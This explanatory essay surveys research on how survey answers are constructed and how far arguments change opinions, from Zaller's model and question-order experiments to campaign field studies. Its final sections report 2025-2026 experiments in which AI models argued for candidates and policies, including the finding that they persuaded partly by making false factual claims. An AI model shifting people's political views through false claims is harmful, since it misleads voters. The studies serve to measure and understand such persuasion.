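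The formula treats all considerations as equally likely to come up, but under the accessibility axiom, recent ones are more likely to. If the new consideration is three times as likely to come to mind as any other, the first person gives the liberal answer 4/5, or 80%, of the time and the second 13/23, or 57%. As this advantage fades, these figures fall to the lasting levels of 67% and 52%. An answer collected straight after a message can therefore exaggerate the message's lasting effect, though the larger figure is the relevant one if the answer itself is what matters.

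People may also draw on several considerations at once. Zaller and Feldman thought in an earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), that a single dominant consideration fitted the evidence better than averaging. Their later response axiom allows for both, depending on how much comes to mind. The number of considerations recalled affects how stable answers are. If 80% of a person's considerations are liberal and the person follows the majority of those recalled, they give the liberal answer 80% of the time when they recall one consideration, 90% when they recall three, and 94% when they recall five. Test-retest agreement rises from 68% to 81% and then to 89%. On this account, people who think about politics a great deal give steadier answers because they draw on more considerations, even when their mix of liberal and conservative considerations is the same as everyone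 else's.

### The 1987 pilot study

Zaller and Feldman tried to observe considerations directly in a pilot study for the National Election Studies. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May 1987 and reached 360 of them again in June. All had taken part in the 1986 national survey, and the researchers included extra people who had scored low on political information. Each interview had three policy questions: whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living, how many services it should provide, and whether it should make a special effort to help Black Americans.

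In what Zaller and Feldman call the retrospective probe, a random half of the respondents answered each question in the normal way and then described what had gone through their minds. In the "stop-and-think" probe, the other half heard each question but, before answering, had to say what came to mind when they thought about its main phrases. For the first question, these were the government ensuring a good standard of living and people getting ahead on their own.

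Staff at the University of Michigan then classified each remark by its subject and by the side it favoured. In the table, the ranges cover the three questions, and all the conflict figures combine what people said in May and June.

| | Retrospective probe | Stop-and-think probe |
|---|---|---|
| Raised considerations on both sides | 26–42% | 63–71% |
| Showed any sign of ambivalence | 36–48% | about 75% |
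| Correlation between thoughts and answer, one interview | about 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Correlation, both interviews combined | about 0.8 | about 0.5 |

The second row also counts people who said they were torn, or who made a single remark that acknowledged both sides. Zaller and Feldman think the retrospective figures are too low, because people who explain an answer mention what led them to it and leave out much of what they believe besides. But the stop-and-think figures may be too high, because that probe asked people about both alternatives in turn, which could lead them to produce a thought in favour of each. According to the ambivalence axiom, most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, but only the stop-and-think figures show a majority doing so.

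Almost everyone in the study who received the stop-and-think probe made at least one relevant remark, and the average was 3.7 per question. This clearly resolved a worry the researchers had, since some readings of Converse imply that a large part of the public would have nothing to say about such issues. More politically aware people made more remarks, but the difference was smaller than in the example of one and ten considerations. On government services, the least aware of five groups made an average of 2.3 remarks and the most aware 4.7. That is close to the difference between holding one consideration on each side and holding two, for which a new argument produces shifts of 17 and 10 points respectively. The real difference could be larger, because people may hold many more considerations than they mention in a short telephone call.

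One respondent, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government services in May because schools were in crisis and badly needed money. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher apparently answered the same question as if it were about two different subjects. Another respondent changed sides even though she raised much the same considerations both times. She believed in self-reliance but also thought the government had duties to people in need. Zaller and Feldman suggest that she may in effect have chosen at random between two real convictions. Converse's model would have classed both respondents as having no opinion.

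If people answer from their considerations, those whose considerations all favour one side should answer more consistently. Among people who received the retrospective probe, 87–96% of those whose remarks all pointed one way gave the same answer a month later. Only 50–59% of those whose remarks were evenly divided did so, though these groups contained just 7 to 11 people each. With the stop-and-think probe, the ranges were 73–88% and 54–63%.

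The retrospective result may be partly circular. People who justify each answer after giving it will make conflicting remarks across the two interviews whenever their answers conflict, whatever caused the change. The correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 have the same problem, because someone who has just chosen a side has a motive to mention reasons that support it. The weaker stop-and-think results are better evidence, since those respondents described their thoughts before they answered. Zaller and Feldman attribute the weaker results mostly to mistakes in classifying remarks, which were more common with that probe. They also acknowledge that the correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

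When the researchers measured conflict within only one interview, it barely predicted whether someone would change sides. They concluded that people often do not feel torn when they answer. Once the teacher had begun thinking about schools, the case against big government probably did not come to mind. If so, asking people how certain they are would miss much of their ambivalence.

The data have other limits. The classifiers disagreed in 10% to 15% of cases, and about a tenth of remarks were too unclear to assign to a side. When a person made several remarks on the same side, it was often impossible to tell whether they were separate considerations or one idea in different words. The counts of L and C in the formula are therefore unreliable. Answers were also unusually stable, which left fewer changes to explain. This may be because the interviews were so close together and people had to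 discuss the issues.

Among the less politically aware, the stop-and-think group gave less consistent answers over time than the retrospective group. This contradicts the prediction that, if people answer unreliably because they recall too little, making them think first should produce steadier answers. On aid to Black Americans, for example, the correlation between May and June answers was 0.53 in the stop-and-think group and 0.79 in the retrospective group. The comparison was uneven, because only the retrospective version explicitly let people say they had no interest in the issue. An average of 38% of the least aware gave no opinion in that version, compared with 4% in the stop-and-think version, so those who did answer the retrospective version probably had firmer views.

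But there may also have been a real effect. The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues had found that asking people to explain their attitudes made the attitudes they reported predict their later behaviour less well, especially when they knew little about the subject. They argued that people asked for reasons think of facts and arguments, and give too little weight to feelings. This still fits the idea that answers depend on what comes to mind, but it counts against the assumption that more thought produces a more representative set of considerations.

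### A running evaluation in place of remembered reasons

The psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park argued in 1986 that people often make up their minds as information arrives. In Zaller and Feldman's summary, each new piece of information raises or lowers an overall evaluation, which the person stores and retrieves when asked. Milton Lodge, Kathleen McGraw and Patrick Stroh applied a similar idea to political candidates in 1989.

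Suppose a voter learns three good things and two bad things about a candidate and counts each as one point, for a score of +1. A month later the voter remembers only the two bad things. Under the RAS model, the voter should give an unfavourable answer, because those are the available considerations. With a running evaluation, the voter should still answer favourably, because the three good things still count towards the score. A running evaluation could therefore explain why psychologists had found cases in which people's judgments had no relation, or even a negative one, to the thoughts they reported.

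The two accounts also differ on what can influence someone's answer. If people keep a running evaluation, reminding them of something they have already counted should not change it, and a message should still affect it after they have forgotten what the message said. In the RAS model, reminders can change an answer, and a consideration that someone cannot recall has no effect.

Zaller and Feldman were sympathetic to the idea of a running evaluation and expected that models of political attitudes would eventually have to include it. But they noted that even its strongest supporters had so far found evidence for it only in judgments of people, not in opinions about policy. Surveys cover so many policies, most of them obscure and many-sided, that nobody could keep a score for each. They also cited the correlations in the pilot study, but these are weak evidence against a running evaluation,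 because people who retrieve a stored verdict can easily think of reasons that fit it. The teacher's reversal is harder to explain this way, since a stored verdict on government services should not have changed from strong support to a demand for cuts within a month unless the teacher had learned something important in between.

When a subject is entirely new to a person, they have no earlier evaluation to retrieve. But someone who reads a text knowing they will have to judge it, as annotators do, could form an evaluation and update it while reading. That judgment would still be constructed, but it would depend more on the order and force of the impressions the text made and less on what the reader remembered at the end.

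### What Zaller later thought he had left out

In 2012 Zaller still considered the core of the RAS model sound, but he had changed his mind about how much of public opinion it covered. In the book, he explained how political leaders shape the positions that people state in surveys, but wrote little about opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. He also included a parable about an imaginary country, Purple Land, where science-minded experts worked out the ideas that later spread to the public. He later abandoned this account because interest groups and activists seemed to be more important sources of new party policies.

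Abortion was Zaller's main example of an opinion that resists leadership. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared the same people's answers from 1982 and 1997. The correlation was 0.59 for abortion and 0.63 for party identification, and only nine of 935 people had no opinion on abortion in 1982. When the parties took opposing positions on abortion, some people who cared about the issue kept their view and changed party. Others, especially those who cared less about it, adopted their party's position. This supports the claim that settled opinions limit persuasion, at least within what Converse called an issue public.

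Other opinions stated in surveys may matter little to the people who state them. Gabriel Lenz found that presidents and presidential candidates could lead their supporters to adopt new positions on major issues, but the supporters gave those positions little weight when they voted. Zaller inferred that many people repeat their party's line without caring much about it. Influencing how people answer a survey can therefore leave what they later do unchanged.

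Surveys can also fail to show a reaction that later proves strong. In 1988, 18% of Americans said that the United States should send troops if Iran attacked Saudi Arabia. Less than two years later, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, more than 75% favoured sending them. Zaller doubts that people answering the earlier question could have predicted this reaction. He borrows the term "latent opinion" from the political scientist V. O. Key for views that emerge only when events and political rivals activate them. If such views exist, a person who constructs an answer from a few passing thoughts may still have lasting dispositions that the question did not bring out.

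Latent opinion also creates a problem for Zaller's evidence about the power of leaders. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson privately expected American involvement in Vietnam to fail, but both believed that voters would punish them for letting the country fall to communism, and neither tried to persuade the public to accept that outcome. If politicians argue mainly for positions they expect the public to accept, researchers who study only those arguments will overestimate how far leaders can move opinion. The Vietnam results show that people followed the messages they received, but people might have rejected other messages.

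Zaller was least certain about measurement error. He had studied under Achen, who blamed unstable answers on vague questions, and he accepted that correcting for error makes the public look considerably more stable and coherent. In 2004, Paul Goren made this correction and found that poorly informed people connected their general values to policies about as well as well-informed people did. Zaller objected that the correction removes all random variation as error, including any variation that comes from conflicting considerations, which is what the RAS model is meant to explain. When he reanalysed some of Goren's cases, applying the same correction to everyone, the link between values and policy opinions was about 60% stronger in the best-informed third than in the least-informed third.

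He nevertheless accepted part of the criticism. People rely heavily on political knowledge to connect unrelated issues, such as abortion and global warming, because they learn from their party which positions go together. They rely on it less to connect a value with a policy that obviously involves it, such as individualism with opposition to food stamps. Someone who knows little about politics may therefore construct an answer to an unfamiliar question from a lasting value, if the question makes the connection plain. That person would then show some resistance to a message that conflicts with the value.

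## Experiments on question wording, question order and invented issues

In Zaller's model, an answer depends on which considerations come to mind, so changing a question, or the questions before it, should change the answers. Survey researchers test this with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly divide a sample into halves and give each half a different version of the questionnaire. Because the division is random, the two halves should hold much the same opinions, and any difference in their answers beyond sampling error comes from the version. With 250 people in each half, identical questions would produce results more than 9 percentage points apart less than one time in twenty.

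Unlike asking the same question repeatedly, this design can detect an influence that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction every time. But each person usually answers only one version, so the experiment measures only the net change and cannot identify who would have answered the other version differently.

### Reporters, speeches and the four steps of an answer

In 1948 interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist newspaper reporters from other countries come in and send home the news as they saw it. 37% said yes when this question came first, and 73% said yes when it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should let American reporters in. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published this result, one of the largest order effects on record, in 1950.

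People who were asked only about communist reporters probably thought about communism. Those who had just said their own country's reporters should be allowed into Russia also had fairness in mind, and recent thoughts are easy to recall under Zaller's accessibility axiom. Some may only have wanted to avoid seeming unfair in front of the interviewer, without changing their opinion of communist reporters.

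*Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports a similar pattern for trade. In March 1983, support for Japan's right to restrict American goods was 27 points higher among people who had just been asked whether the United States could restrict Japanese goods.

A change of wording can matter as much as a change of order. In December 1983 the same researchers asked half of a national sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. About 37% would not allow the speeches, but only 19% would forbid them, even though the two positions are logically identical. One explanation is that forbidding sounds harsher than not allowing, so a person who mildly dislikes such speeches may say no to both questions.

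Roger Tourangeau's paper in *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, divides the respondent's task into understanding the question, recalling what is relevant, making a judgment and selecting a response. Changing a question can affect any of these steps, so these experiments need not all work in the same way. For example, answers to a general question about happiness sometimes change when it follows a question about the respondent's marriage. Norman Bradburn's explanation was that people take the general question to cover everything they have not yet been asked about, so the order changes what they think it means.

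Zaller's model mainly concerns recall. The reporters experiment fits it well, because the earlier question supplied a reason people might not otherwise have thought of. The speeches experiment fits it less well, because someone may have had a firm opinion of such speeches for years and still have to decide whether "forbid" matches that opinion.

### Laws that nobody could have heard of

George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati studied answers about invented laws more carefully than Gill had with the Metallic Metals Act. Around 1980 they reported asking people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which they had made up, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion when the interviewer did not mention that they might not have one. When the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion, about a tenth or fewer gave one.

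The polling company YouGov later repeated the question in Britain. According to Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, 18% gave an opinion, with 9% for repeal and 9% against. Random answers would produce an even split, but so would guesses based on the Act's name, since "public affairs" could mean almost anything.

In 1980 Schuman and Presser published experiments on two real but obscure measures, the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978 and the Monetary Control Bill of 1979. Roughly three in ten respondents gave an opinion when the question had no "don't know" option, and roughly one in ten did when it had one. Schuman and Presser concluded that people made an educated but often wrong guess about what the measure would do, then answered sensibly on that basis. For example, someone who supposes that "monetary control" means fighting inflation can have good reasons to favour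 it.

Sturgis and Smith found that British respondents looked for a likely meaning in the question and then answered in line with their party loyalties and the political arguments of the day, so they too reject the idea of a mental coin toss. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a non-existent policy. Those who knew more about politics were less likely to, though knowledge made less difference than interest.

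Political interest was more strongly linked to giving an opinion when the question about interest came first. People who have just called themselves interested may feel that they ought to have a view. If so, the earlier question affected whether they answered, while the policy's name and their own loyalties affected which side they took.

Respondents who guess what a law is about from its name may have a settled opinion on that subject. A different name could still reverse their answer without changing their beliefs about inflation or trade.

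### What a "don't know" option removes

Offering a "don't know" option greatly reduces the number of opinions people give on invented laws. However, *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of the field, found that pollsters cannot clean up their data by always offering one, because studies of ordinary survey questions had not shown that the option made the remaining answers more reliable.

An example shows why this is surprising. Suppose 70 of 100 people have fixed opinions and the other 30 answer by tossing a coin. If all of them answer the same question twice, 85% will give the same answer both times. Now suppose 20 of the coin-tossers choose "don't know" and drop out. Agreement among the remaining 80 should rise to about 94%, because 70 of them have fixed opinions. If researchers do not find such a rise, the people who choose "don't know" cannot mostly be coin-tossers.

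Krosnick lists other reasons why people say they have no opinion. Some feel torn, some do not understand the question, some think only an expert is entitled to an opinion, and some want to avoid the work of forming an answer. In studies where interviewers pressed people who had said they had no opinion, the answers these people then gave were valid enough to predict other things about them. This also weakens one explanation of Zaller and Feldman's pilot study, in which the half of the sample who could say that an issue did not interest them gave steadier answers.

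A "don't know" option removes people who have nothing to report, such as those asked about a law that does not exist. On a real issue, it also removes many people who could have produced a meaningful answer from considerations they already held.

### Answers that are good enough

Krosnick's wider theory is a rival explanation for many of these results. Answering a question properly takes effort, and a long questionnaire requires that effort dozens of times from people who gain little by it. Some respondents therefore settle for a merely satisfactory answer, which Krosnick calls satisficing, a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon.

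In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps of answering but carelessly, recalling only a reason or two. In strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgment and pick whatever answer looks easy to defend. Krosnick expects satisficing when the question is difficult, when the respondent finds it hard to think through such questions, and when the respondent has little motivation to answer well.

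The theory explains why the order of answer options tends to have opposite effects in written and spoken lists. People reading a list tend to favour options near the top, because they look for reasons to accept each option as they come to it and may stop at the first reasonable one. People listening to an interviewer read the list aloud have the most time to think about the last options and tend to favour those. Krosnick found that, for questions without a rating scale, every order effect in studies of written lists favoured early options and nearly every effect in studies of spoken lists favoured late ones. The effects were also larger among people with weaker cognitive skills.

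Krosnick explains acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, in the same way. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Acquiescence is more common when questions are hard and when people are tired, as the theory predicts. A related habit is giving the same score to everything in a series rated on one scale. He reports that rankings are generally more reliable than ratings, and that in one study the ratings became as valid as the rankings once the researchers removed the people who did this.

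Satisficing theory and Zaller's model overlap on weak satisficing. A respondent who recalls one consideration instead of five still answers from considerations, but from a smaller sample. The accounts differ on strong satisficing, because a respondent who skips recall may have a settled opinion and not consult it. An answer that depends on the order of the options is then evidence of low effort, but does not show whether the person had an opinion. Better pay, shorter sessions or clearer questions should reduce such effects but would not give people opinions they lack.

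Some experimental results are hard to explain as respondents saving effort. People who applied the standard from the question about American reporters to communist ones had to connect two questions, which takes more thought than answering each alone. The guesses that Sturgis and Smith describe also take some effort. Satisficing is a more convincing explanation for acquiescence and the effects of answer-option order than for these results.

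### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Psychologists found similar inconsistencies in the laboratory, with options that people could see in full. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared pairs of bets. One pair was:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
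| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

A bet's average value is the amount won times the probability of winning, minus the amount lost times the probability of losing. The long shot's average value is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. The bets are worth almost the same on average, so a person could reasonably prefer either.

Participants chose between the bets in each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose someone who chose the safe bet prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. These prices imply that the long shot is worth more to that person, although they turned it down. A trader could sell them the long shot for $5, exchange it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and buy that back for $3.80. The person would end up with no bet and $1.20 less.

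In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer. Switching from choosing to pricing therefore shifted the students' preferences in a predictable direction. Carelessness alone should have produced both kinds of reversal about equally often, because the bets were so evenly matched. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning.

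In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that preference reversals came from flaws in the experiments and would not matter for economics. The reversals persisted even when they used real money and took other precautions. Lack of effort is therefore a less likely explanation, though incentives of a few dollars cannot rule it out.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the method of asking helps shape those preferences. Theories of rational choice assume what he called procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should produce the same ranking. When choosing and pricing produce opposite rankings, there is no more reason to trust one method than the other to reveal the true ranking.

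The students came to the task with some stable preferences, since nearly everyone prefers more money to less and a better chance to a worse one. But they had no fixed rate for trading one against the other, so the rate they used depended on the format of the question. An annotator who values accuracy and clarity, but has never had to weigh a small loss of one against a gain in the other, could likewise favour one output in a comparison but give the other output a higher score.

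### Do strong opinions resist a change of question?

These findings might lead one to assume that wording and order mainly affect people with weak opinions. Krosnick and Schuman found this assumption in the writings of pollsters and academics, including Converse, from the 1940s onward, but could find only three earlier studies that had tested it, with inconsistent results. They brought together 27 split-ballot experiments from national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. After the question of interest, interviewers asked how strongly people felt about the issue, how important it was to their vote, or how certain they were.

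The table gives their results by type of change. A positive figure means the change had a larger effect on people with weaker opinions.

| What differed between versions | Experiments | Extra effect on weaker opinions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answer options | 4 | 2.8 |
| Order of the questions | 5 | 2.8 |
| "Forbid" or "allow" | 2 | −10.0 |
| Counterargument included or not | 9 | −2.8 |
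| Agree/disagree or a choice of two statements | 4 | −5.4 |
| Middle option offered or not | 3 | 17.2 |
| All experiments | 27 | −0.4 |

Only the figure for the middle option differed reliably from zero in the expected direction. When interviewers asked whether penalties for marijuana should be stricter or less strict, adding "about the same as they are now" raised the share giving that answer by 23 points among people who did not feel strongly and by 10 points among those who did. Krosnick and Schuman's explanation is that strong opinions tend to be extreme, so few people with strong feelings want a middle option.

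For the other changes, people with strong opinions moved about as much as everyone else. The 1983 experiment on speeches against democracy produced a difference of 17 points among people who were very certain of their views and 19 among those who found the issue difficult. In a 1984 version, the whole effect came from people with strong feelings. The two results differ so much that the average of −10 for these experiments deserves little weight.

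Early results had looked more promising. In 1979, fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if they had just been asked about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. Her reason may have seemed weaker by comparison. The order of the questions shifted support by 28 points among people who found abortion a difficult issue and by 10 among the very certain. But in three repetitions, the shifts for the same two groups were 18 and 15 points, 12 and 8, and 22 and 25. Krosnick and Schuman attributed the first result to chance.

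Some of their conclusions depend on how one measures an effect. In late 1982 they asked whether American oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. Moving the first option to the end raised its share from 8% to 17% among people who were very certain and from 29% to 47% among the others. The increase in percentage points was twice as large among the others. But the odds of choosing the option (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) rose by a factor of about 2.4 among the very certain and 2.2 among the others. In the Bradley-Terry formula, both changes correspond to a shift of 0.8 to 0.9 in the gap between the options.

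Krosnick and Schuman preferred to use odds for individual experiments, because a group already at 92% on one side has little room to move. Measured in odds, the effect was the same in both groups. But someone seeking more answers for one side would have gained twice as many from the uncertain group, where opinion was closer to evenly split. The figures in the table are differences in percentage points, so the overall result does not depend on using odds.

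The nine experiments with counterarguments come closest to persuasion. In one, interviewers asked about a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun, and for some respondents added that it might interfere too much with the right to own guns. Across the nine experiments, the counterarguments lowered support by about 1 to 12 points, and people with strong feelings were not consistently less affected. Krosnick and Schuman inferred that response effects mostly do not work by changing people's minds, because earlier studies had found that strong opinions resist persuasive messages. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on the earlier studies, since their own experiments did not measure whether anyone's opinion had changed.

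### Whether the measures of strength were good enough

A single question about certainty or importance may be too crude to separate settled opinions from the rest. Lavine and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, measured attitude strength three weeks before testing the effect of earlier questions. People with weak attitudes showed a significantly larger effect on one of two issues. In another experiment, strength made a difference when they measured it with many questions covering several aspects, but not when they used a single question.

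Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, tested several measures of opinion strength, including how quickly people answered and how extreme their positions were. Different measures predicted susceptibility to different response effects, but none predicted it for all of them, and a combined index was not a reliable predictor either. They concluded that response effects have several causes and that the strength of an opinion is not a single quality.

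People can also construct an answer on the spot when asked how strongly they hold an opinion. In *Forming Judgement of Attitude Certainty, Intensity, and Importance*, Haddock, Rothman and colleagues asked people for either three or seven arguments about doctor-assisted suicide. People with moderate views then rated their opinions as stronger if they had produced three arguments for their own side, which is easy, or seven for the other side, which is hard. They seem to have judged how firmly they believed by how easy or hard the task was. Someone's stated certainty is therefore weak evidence that they held the opinion before being asked.

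Krosnick and Schuman still had grounds for trusting their measures. Other studies had shown that people who call an issue important, or say they feel strongly about it, give more stable answers over time and resist persuasion better. If the measures had just been noisy, the 27 experiments should still have shown a weak tendency in the expected direction, but apart from those on the middle option, they showed no consistent direction.

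Strong opinions are generally more stable over time than weak ones, but in these experiments most of them were no more resistant to changes in question wording. A person can hold the same view of abortion or free speech for decades without having a fixed way to turn it into an answer to a particular question. A large response effect is therefore poor evidence that respondents lacked opinions, and it cannot show how far an argument would have moved them. Annotators who are certain which output is better may be somewhat harder to persuade, but their certainty may do little to reduce the effects of task order or format.

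## Persuasion experiments on settled and unsettled opinions

Changing a question can alter people's answers without changing their minds. To measure how much arguments change opinions, researchers randomly choose who receives a message, then compare the opinions of people who did and didn't receive it. The reply to the ceiling argument rests on the assumption that political messages have small effects because political opinions are settled. If so, similar messages should have larger effects where opinions are less settled.

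### Campaign contact in general elections

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. In these experiments, American campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters during real elections through letters, phone calls, advertisements or home visits.

Contact in the last two months before a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Campaigns thus persuaded about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Kalla and Broockman concluded that the best estimate of the effect was zero.

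The earlier studies of personal contact were imprecise, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door. It first recruited voters for an online survey, which covered many subjects so that voters would be less likely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then gave either a political message or a placebo message to whoever answered the door, and the researchers compared only people the canvassers had reached. Combining the new results with earlier studies of personal contact close to an election gave an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

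Inattention cannot fully explain these small effects, because canvassers spoke to these voters face to face. A rival campaign could not have cancelled the effects by replying only to the voters who received the message, because it did not know who they were. However, rival messages that reached everyone could have made each new argument less persuasive. The experiments also mostly measured the effect of one more contact, and Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign.

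### Votes without party labels

Campaigns had more success with ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a proposed law. Contact moved support by an average of 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. The average covers 23 estimates from only five studies, and 12 of those estimates come from one study of letters to voters.

The average effect in primary elections, in which voters choose a party's candidate, was 4.51 points. Kalla and Broockman describe this effect as clearly significant, but its interval runs from −1.40 to 10.42, which includes zero. The individual estimates range from 0.4 to 42.3 points, and the two most precise are 0.4 and 1.4. The evidence that primary voters are easier to persuade is therefore much weaker than the evidence for ballot measures.

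Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that a party label gives voters an easy way to decide, and that without one they pay more attention to other information. But primaries and ballot measures also tend to involve people and proposals that voters know little about. Two of the new experiments allow a closer comparison because they covered several contests in the same visit.

In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers argued for candidates for president and the Senate, then offered leaflets about the governor's race and a nonpartisan election to the state Supreme Court. The estimated effects were −1.3 points for president, 2.2 for the Senate, 3.7 for governor and about 9 for the court. Only the court effect differed reliably from zero. The pattern fits the idea that unfamiliar candidates without party labels are easier to promote, although the difference between the governor and court effects could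 be due to chance. Some people may also have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

In Ohio that August, canvassers discussed the presidential and Senate races, both of which had party labels. Immediately afterwards, support rose by about 6 points for the Senate candidate but by less than 1 point for the presidential candidate. Voters probably knew less about the Senate candidates, so familiarity may matter even when party labels are present. But a June experiment on the same Senate race found almost no effect, so unfamiliarity alone is probably not enough for canvassing to work.

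### What voters already know

Voters may resist campaign messages out of loyalty to their party, or they may already know so much about the candidates that one more fact makes little difference. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) compared these explanations using four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election. They randomly assigned people to see messages for or against Donald Trump or Joe Biden (Kalla, *When information about candidates persuades voters*, Niskanen Center).

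Broockman and Kalla found that voters were easier to persuade about Biden, whom they knew less about, than about Trump, who had been president for almost four years. Party loyalty alone gives little reason to expect this difference, since both candidates had party labels. In an interview with The Ringer, Broockman gave the finding as a reason to doubt the common advice that a campaign should concentrate on attacking its opponent.

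What people already know about an issue could limit how much an argument persuades them, even if loyalty and stubbornness play no part. In Zaller's model, someone who already holds many considerations changes their opinion little when they accept one more. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that people are rejecting the argument.

Earlier exposure can also hide an argument's effect. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, point out that most experimenters pay little attention to pretreatment, meaning what participants saw or heard before the study. They examined how pretreatment affects results in one study where they controlled people's earlier exposure and another where it had occurred naturally.

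Suppose an argument moves people by 10 points the first time they hear it and has no effect after that. If 80% of participants already know the argument, the experiment will show an average effect of only 2 points. The average is small because the argument had already moved most participants before the experiment, but a researcher might conclude that people are hard to persuade. In politics, this problem is worst for arguments that parties and newspapers have repeated for months. A new argument about an unfamiliar proposal could have a much larger effect on the same people.

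Effects in general elections may therefore be small partly because earlier messages have already persuaded voters. This weakens the ceiling argument, because the effect of one more message on people who have heard hundreds does not show how far a first message could move someone.

### Elections and ballot measures in AI experiments

In 2025, two large projects tested whether conversations with AI systems could change political opinions. One, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, studied presidential elections in the United States and Poland and a federal election in Canada. People talked with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

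In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points among people who preferred the opposing candidate. The effects on candidate preference were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements.

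Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Many voters had probably thought less about this proposal than about Trump, and it had no party label, so the results fit the pattern in campaign experiments. But effects were also large in the Canadian and Polish elections, where voters knew which parties or political camps the candidates represented. Party cues alone evidently do not keep persuasion as low as it was in the American presidential race.

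The elections differed in more ways than voters' familiarity with the candidates. American voters may have been more polarised, and the models may have had better arguments in some contests than in others. The larger effects in Canada and Poland therefore suggest, but cannot establish, that familiarity caused the difference. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to ordinary political settings.

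The second project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Its most persuasive system moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Additional training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that the models in both projects persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, some of them false.

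### AI systems against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in the same setting. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation. Some talked with an AI persuader and others with a human one, but nobody was told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. Conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes.

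The table shows average effects compared with the control group, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, first two studies combined | 13.9 |

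The debaters chose the ten proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, so opinions on these issues may have been unusually easy to change. But all the persuaders argued about the same proposals, and the AI systems had an advantage on every one.

The effects of the human persuaders matter as much for the ceiling argument as those of the AI. Members of the public with no training and little time to prepare moved opinions by almost 5 points, while experienced canvassers in general elections had almost no effect on voting. The AI experiments therefore produced larger effects than canvassing did partly because people read the arguments closely, nobody argued the other side, and the researchers measured opinions immediately.

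The units also differ, since a shift of 14 points on an agreement scale does not mean that 14% of people changed sides. Kalla and Broockman convert changes on their survey scales by treating half a standard deviation as 25 percentage points of support, which is reasonable in an evenly divided election. If the standard deviation on the AI experiments' scale were 28 points, a 14-point shift would be half a standard deviation, or 25 percentage points of support by the same conversion. The difference in units therefore probably does not explain why the effects in the AI experiments look so much larger than those of campaigns.

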